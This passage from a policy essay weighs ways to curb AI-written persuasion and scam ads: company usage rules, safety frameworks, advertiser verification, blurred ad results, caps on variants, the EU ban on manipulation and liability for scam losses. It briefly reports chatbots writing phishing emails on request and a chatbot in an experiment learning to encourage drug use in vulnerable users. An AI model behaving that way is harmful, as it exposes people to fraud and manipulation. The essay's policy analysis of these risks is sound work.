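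The European Commission met advertisers, platforms and others on November 4, 2026, to review early experience with the Political Advertising Regulation and make compliance easier (European Commission, *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation*, 2026). Easier compliance might lead some platforms to carry political ads again, which would at least return those ads to the public archives.

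### Writing

AI companies can refuse to write for some senders, and their rules on politics differ. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban political campaigning and lobbying, along with fraud and scams. Anthropic used to ban campaign content too, but in September 2025 it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive voters, disrupt elections or target voters. Google's generative AI policy bans fraud, deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes, but not political persuasion as such.

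A campaign that asked for 20 versions of a speech on bus fares would therefore break OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's. Asking Claude to rewrite the speech for each voter in a database would probably break Anthropic's rules too.

There is little evidence that these rules stop determined senders. The companies close accounts that run influence operations, but workers in the scam compounds still used ChatGPT every day, and several chatbots wrote phishing emails when Reuters asked them to. The rules are hard to enforce because the requests often look innocent. "Make this reply sound warmer" could come from a scammer or a nervous man on a dating site. Refusing all such requests would mostly hurt people like him, and a scammer could switch to an open-weights model.

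The companies also publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards if a model becomes dangerously capable, but they disagree about whether the frameworks should cover persuasion. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk in its first framework but removed it in April 2025, and now deals with it through usage rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that could be misused to change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm on a large scale. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's framework set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but none for persuasion.

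Even Google's threshold would do little about ordinary message testing, because a loop that makes a fundraising email 30 percent better, or helps a scammer find ten more victims, falls far short of severe harm on a large scale. Each company's framework also covers only its own models, and the small Llama model in the 77,000-person study became about as persuasive as GPT-4o once researchers added a reward model.

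### Verifying who is behind an ad

A fraudster banned by Meta can return the same day with a new email address. Verification requires advertisers to prove their identity before their ads run, so a banned fraudster needs a new identity as well as a new account to return each time.

Taiwan ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products in 2023, then extended the duty to all advertisers in 2024. Meta's staff expected a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad and calculated that the total would exceed the company's profits in Taiwan. Taiwan's digital ministry says that over the following year investment-scam ads fell by 96 percent and ads impersonating people by 94 percent, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025).

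Verification probably caused only part of that fall. Taiwan also began scanning ads with its own AI system and opened a portal where people could report them. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the ministry credited the scanning with cutting fake celebrity ads from more than 30,000 a week to fewer than 1,000. In Meta's own tests, also described by Carrier Management, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29 percent in the places that required it. If verification had removed 29 of every 100 investment-scam ads in Taiwan, the other measures would have had to remove another 67 to reach the ministry's figure.

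The 29 percent figure also overstates the worldwide benefit, because Meta's delivery system showed the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. According to an internal Meta document, the harm would move with the ads. When only one country requires advertiser verification, it therefore protects its own residents partly by shifting harm to people elsewhere.

Enforcement has been lighter than Meta feared. The first penalty was NT$1 million (about $33,000), for two failures to disclose who was behind ads and who had paid for them (Taipei Times, 2025). Penalties in 2025 totaled about $590,000 for four violations.

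Most other governments leave verification to the platforms. Google says its identity checks already cover more than 98 percent of the ads people see, and it is extending a stricter check on financial advertisers to the entire EU (Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe*). Meta (2026) plans for verified advertisers to bring in 90 percent of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70 percent in March, with the rest coming from businesses it considers low-risk. Revenue share can overstate how many advertisers are verified, because a few large companies bring in much of the money. In November, Meta's policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan said 50 percent of its advertisers were verified (Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026)).

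The remaining 10 percent could matter a great deal, because it is roughly $16 billion of Meta's $164.5 billion revenue in 2024. That is more than twice the $7 billion a year that Meta estimated it earned from "higher risk" scam ads. Whether the plan works depends on how well Meta can tell a legitimate business, such as an ice cream shop, from a fraudster posing as one.

Meta estimates that verifying every advertiser would cost it about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 percent of its revenue ($7.9 billion). A vendor quoted at least $20 per advertiser. If platforms passed that fee on, the bird charity would barely notice, but a tenants' group that wants to spend $30 on one ad might give up. Activists who have reason to hide from their government would also lose their anonymity.

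Fraudsters could afford the $20 too, since the $136 lost by one victim would cover six checks, but they would still need stolen documents or people willing to lend their names. In September 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs was still asking platforms to do more to stop banned advertisers from returning through related accounts. In a preliminary finding against Meta on December 3, the European Commission named advertiser verification as one possible remedy. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of Meta's worldwide turnover.

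### Limits on new accounts and small audiences

A platform can also limit the reach of unfamiliar advertisers at first. According to an earlier statement by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Google restricts how widely some of them can show ads, so that fraudsters can't use new accounts to spread large volumes of ads. This might help, because a 2022 analysis in Meta's documents found that 70 percent of its newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illegal goods or "low quality" products.

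In the break-even example from the section on fraud, one person in 100,000 pays. If a new account could reach only 10,000 people before a review, a scammer would need about ten accounts per victim. Verification makes those accounts harder to get, so the limit and verification work better together. I have found no experiment that isolates the effect of Google's limit or a similar one. Such a limit also slows honest newcomers, such as a relief group that forms the day after a flood and needs to reach the whole region that week.

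A minimum audience size would require every version of an ad to be available to at least, say, 1,000 people. This would stop a sender from writing an ad for one person, but it would hardly affect testing on a crowd, which needs about that many readers per variant anyway. Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages based on one fact about the reader did as well as those based on nine, so senders would lose little if that result holds. Neither the DSA nor Regulation 2024/900 sets such a minimum. A minimum would work best against a sender who wants to reach one official or one family, and it wouldn't apply to email or private chats unless a law extended it.

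### Blurring the results

Selection depends on accurate feedback, so a platform could slow the loop by reporting results less precisely. Suppose it adds random noise with a standard deviation of v to the effect it reports for each variant. The gain formula from the section on testing becomes

expected gain = σ² / √(σ² + s² + v²) × m(K)

The table uses the earlier example of 100 variants and 100,000 respondents.

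| Noise added to each result (v, in points) | Winner's average true lead (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.30 |

A sender can partly undo the noise by uploading every variant four times as separate ads and averaging the results. Noise of 1 point then shrinks to 0.5, and the sender's gain rises back to 0.74. To prevent this, the platform would have to add the same noise to identical ads, but the sender could get around that by changing a comma in each copy. Noise therefore works better with a cap on variants and with verification, which makes it harder to spread copies over several accounts.

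Reporting only a sample of the responses has a similar effect. If the platform reported one response in ten, the gain from testing 100 variants would fall to 0.40 points. But a sender who knew this would test about 15 variants instead and gain 0.57 points, more than three-fifths of the 0.93 points that is the best possible with full data.

Delaying test results reduces the number of rounds a campaign can use. As described earlier, testing 1,000 variants in two rounds gave about twice the gain of testing them all at once. If results arrived a week late, a campaign with ten days left could act on only one round.

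To protect privacy, Apple's measurement system for many ads that promote iPhone apps already waits at least a day before reporting an install and gives less detail when few people responded. Google built a system for Chrome that added noise to ad results, but announced in October 2025 that it would retire the system. Apple's related 2021 rule, which requires apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps, gives the best hint of what such limits cost. Meta estimated that Apple's changes would reduce its 2022 sales by about $10 billion. That figure includes the effects of worse targeting as well as worse measurement, and much of the loss came from legitimate advertisers.

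Blurred results also can't stop a sender who can measure success another way. The bird charity sees gifts arrive in its account, a fraudster sees payments, and a rich campaign can pay for surveys. Senders who want to change opinions cheaply depend most on a platform's figures.

### Capping variants

In 2021, Meta limited the number of ads a page could run at once, mainly because advertisers with too many ads gave its delivery system too little data on each. The limits ranged from 250 for small advertisers to 20,000 for the largest. Even the lowest limit is well above the 50 to 60 variants that would be best for a sender with 100,000 respondents. A cap of ten would reduce that sender's gain only from 0.93 to 0.74 points, because the first few variants provide most of the benefit.

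A cap that low would also inconvenience a shop with 500 products, which needs 500 ads that aren't variants of one another. A rule could count only ads with the same aim, but then someone would have to decide which ads share an aim.

According to *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* (Hutchinson, 2026), Meta also limited campaign ads in the week before the 2026 US midterms. In earlier elections, campaigns could keep running old political ads during this period but not add new ones. Such a freeze stops a campaign from adding new variants in response to the latest results, although the campaign can still move money to the old ads that work best. It also stops an honest candidate from using a new ad to answer a false claim that appears five days before the vote.

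### Liability for manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. A violation has several parts:

- An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits a weakness due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.
- This materially distorts someone's behavior. For manipulative techniques, it must also appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision.
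- The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. It covers systems that manipulate people harmfully even if nobody intended it, and the European Commission's guidelines from the same month extend it to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training. If a company's chatbot learned to encourage drug use in vulnerable users, as one did in an experiment by Williams and colleagues, the company therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that no engineer had asked for it.

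The ban applies only above a threshold of significant harm, so it doesn't affect most of the loop. If the bird charity's software learned to send lonely supporters the flood email because loneliness made them give, each might lose $30, which is hardly significant harm. A fake investment that takes someone's savings easily meets the threshold, but fraud was already a crime. The ban probably adds the most protection between those cases, such as when a legal gambling site's software learns to write to people in debt just after payday. The guidelines treat ordinary personalized advertising as lawful, which protects honest senders but means regulators must prove that a particular system violated the ban. They would need the sender's records to prove this, and many EU countries were late in appointing the authorities that would request them.

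Since October 30, 2026, Meta's terms have made advertisers solely responsible for the changes its AI makes to their ads, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*. If Meta's tool invented a detail about the marsh because such details get clicks, the charity would be responsible. A large company can pay someone to check every version, but a small charity will more likely turn the tool off or take the risk.

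### Liability for scam losses

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost, which gives the recipient's bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use. Refunds help victims, but the scammer keeps any money that has already left the account. Fraud checks also delay some honest payments. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with fraud in users' posts, but the regulator left the Act's separate duties on paid scam ads to a later phase.

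Since December 2024, Singapore has also required banks and phone companies to cover losses from some phishing scams if they neglected set duties, such as alerting customers. Platforms don't have to cover these losses, though Singapore has ordered Meta to act against impersonation and said it would expand its verification rules.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, is broader. It can require banks, phone companies and platforms to take reasonable steps against scams, but only after the government designates their industry. It includes fines of around A$50 million and gives victims a route to compensation. In October 2026, the government also introduced a Digital Duty of Care Bill, which *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Taha, 2026) lists among that month's main changes in content moderation.

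Making platforms pay for scam losses could change their behavior more than requiring them to verify advertisers. According to Carrier Management, Meta calculated that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, close to the $9.9 billion that verifying all advertisers worldwide might cost in fees and lost revenue. Verification in Europe and Britain alone would presumably cost much less, so liability could give Meta a financial reason to verify advertisers there that it otherwise lacks. EU negotiators agreed on a limited form of liability in November 2025, under which a platform would have to reimburse banks for refunds if it knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. A platform facing such bills might also reject honest advertisers who looked slightly suspicious.

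### What US law allows

American governments can punish fraud and deceptive advertising, but the First Amendment protects most political persuasion, including much that is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a statement doesn't lose protection merely because it is a lie. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election deepfakes. One violated the First Amendment, and the other conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

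Limits on data face a similar obstacle. Vermont once barred drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to tailor their sales pitches. The Supreme Court struck that law down in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), partly because it singled out marketers while letting others use the same records. A US consent rule like the EU's would invite the same objection if it applied only to political campaigns. A general privacy law would be more likely to survive a court challenge.

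Rules about delivery are also easier to defend because they don't depend on what a message argues. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that calls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's consent under an existing law on robocalls. It later fined a consultant $6 million over calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice, though under a rule against faking caller ID.

States will probably keep writing most of the new rules. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Democrats' midterm victory upended Republican plans to override state laws on AI and privacy.

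### Do the limits favor large or established senders?

Charities and small campaigns rely on testing too, and they have fewer alternatives when a platform takes it away. But rich campaigns gain more from it, as the simulation by Hewitt and colleagues showed, so some limits would narrow the gap between rich and small campaigns. If each sender chose the best number of variants, noise of 1 point would cut the gain by about a third, from 0.57 to 0.37 points, for a sender with 10,000 respondents, and by nearly half, from 1.28 to 0.67 points, for one with a million. Rules that impose fixed costs would widen the gap, because a national party can hire a lawyer to write consent forms and keep records, while a candidate for a town council probably can't.

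People disagree more sharply about bans on political ads. Who Targets Me argues that ending such ads in the EU helped the far right. In the three months before Germany's 2025 election, parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online ads. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75 percent of that, about a tenth of what the Greens spent. The ban took online ads away from parties that relied on them, while the AfD kept its large free audience on social media.

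The Dutch research program AlgoSoc describes a more hopeful possibility, that a ban on ads could reduce the advantage of well-funded parties. Dachwitz found in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (2026) that campaigns in eastern Germany seemed more varied without ads, but feed algorithms had become more important and rewarded populism.

All three could be right about who loses a tool even if the ban changed few votes. Political ads have fairly small effects in the research AlgoSoc cites, and Acronym's 754 ads per person barely changed turnout. Who Targets Me's claim that the missing ads "probably helped shape the result" in Saxony-Anhalt therefore needs stronger evidence than the spending figures. The worry about new candidates is more convincing, because they may have no other quick way to reach voters, whereas a well-known party can do without ads.

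A cap on digital ad spending would limit large campaigns and reduce what the richest ones gain from testing, while still letting small campaigns advertise. Who Targets Me's *Better regulation for digital political advertising in the UK* (2026) proposes capping each party's digital ad spending at a third of its regulated budget or £1 million, whichever is higher, but never more than half the budget. A candidate could spend up to £5,000 or a third of their spending limit, whichever is higher. The proposal isn't law, and in the US the Supreme Court has treated limits on campaign spending as limits on speech since 1976.

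### Where offenders can go instead

A sender can get around most controls on writing messages by running an open-weights model on their own computer, where a usage policy can't be enforced. They can then send the messages through private apps.

Moving away from the large platforms is harder. Without Meta's ad delivery system, a scammer has to find phone numbers, get past spam controls and persuade strangers to reply. Many investment scams therefore begin with an ad and move to a private chat only after the victim has shown interest. Whichever model wrote the messages, advertiser verification applies before the move to a private chat, and bank checks apply when the victim tries to pay.

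Bank checks are less of a threat to political campaigns, many of which already use texts and private groups. If strict rules cover ads but not those channels, campaigns could shift towards messages that only the recipient sees. Regulation 2024/900 partly avoids this, because its consent rule also covers newsletters when a sender uses personal data to choose who gets which message. No platform holds a public archive of newsletters, so enforcing the rule for them would require a complaint from a recipient or an inspection of the sender's records.
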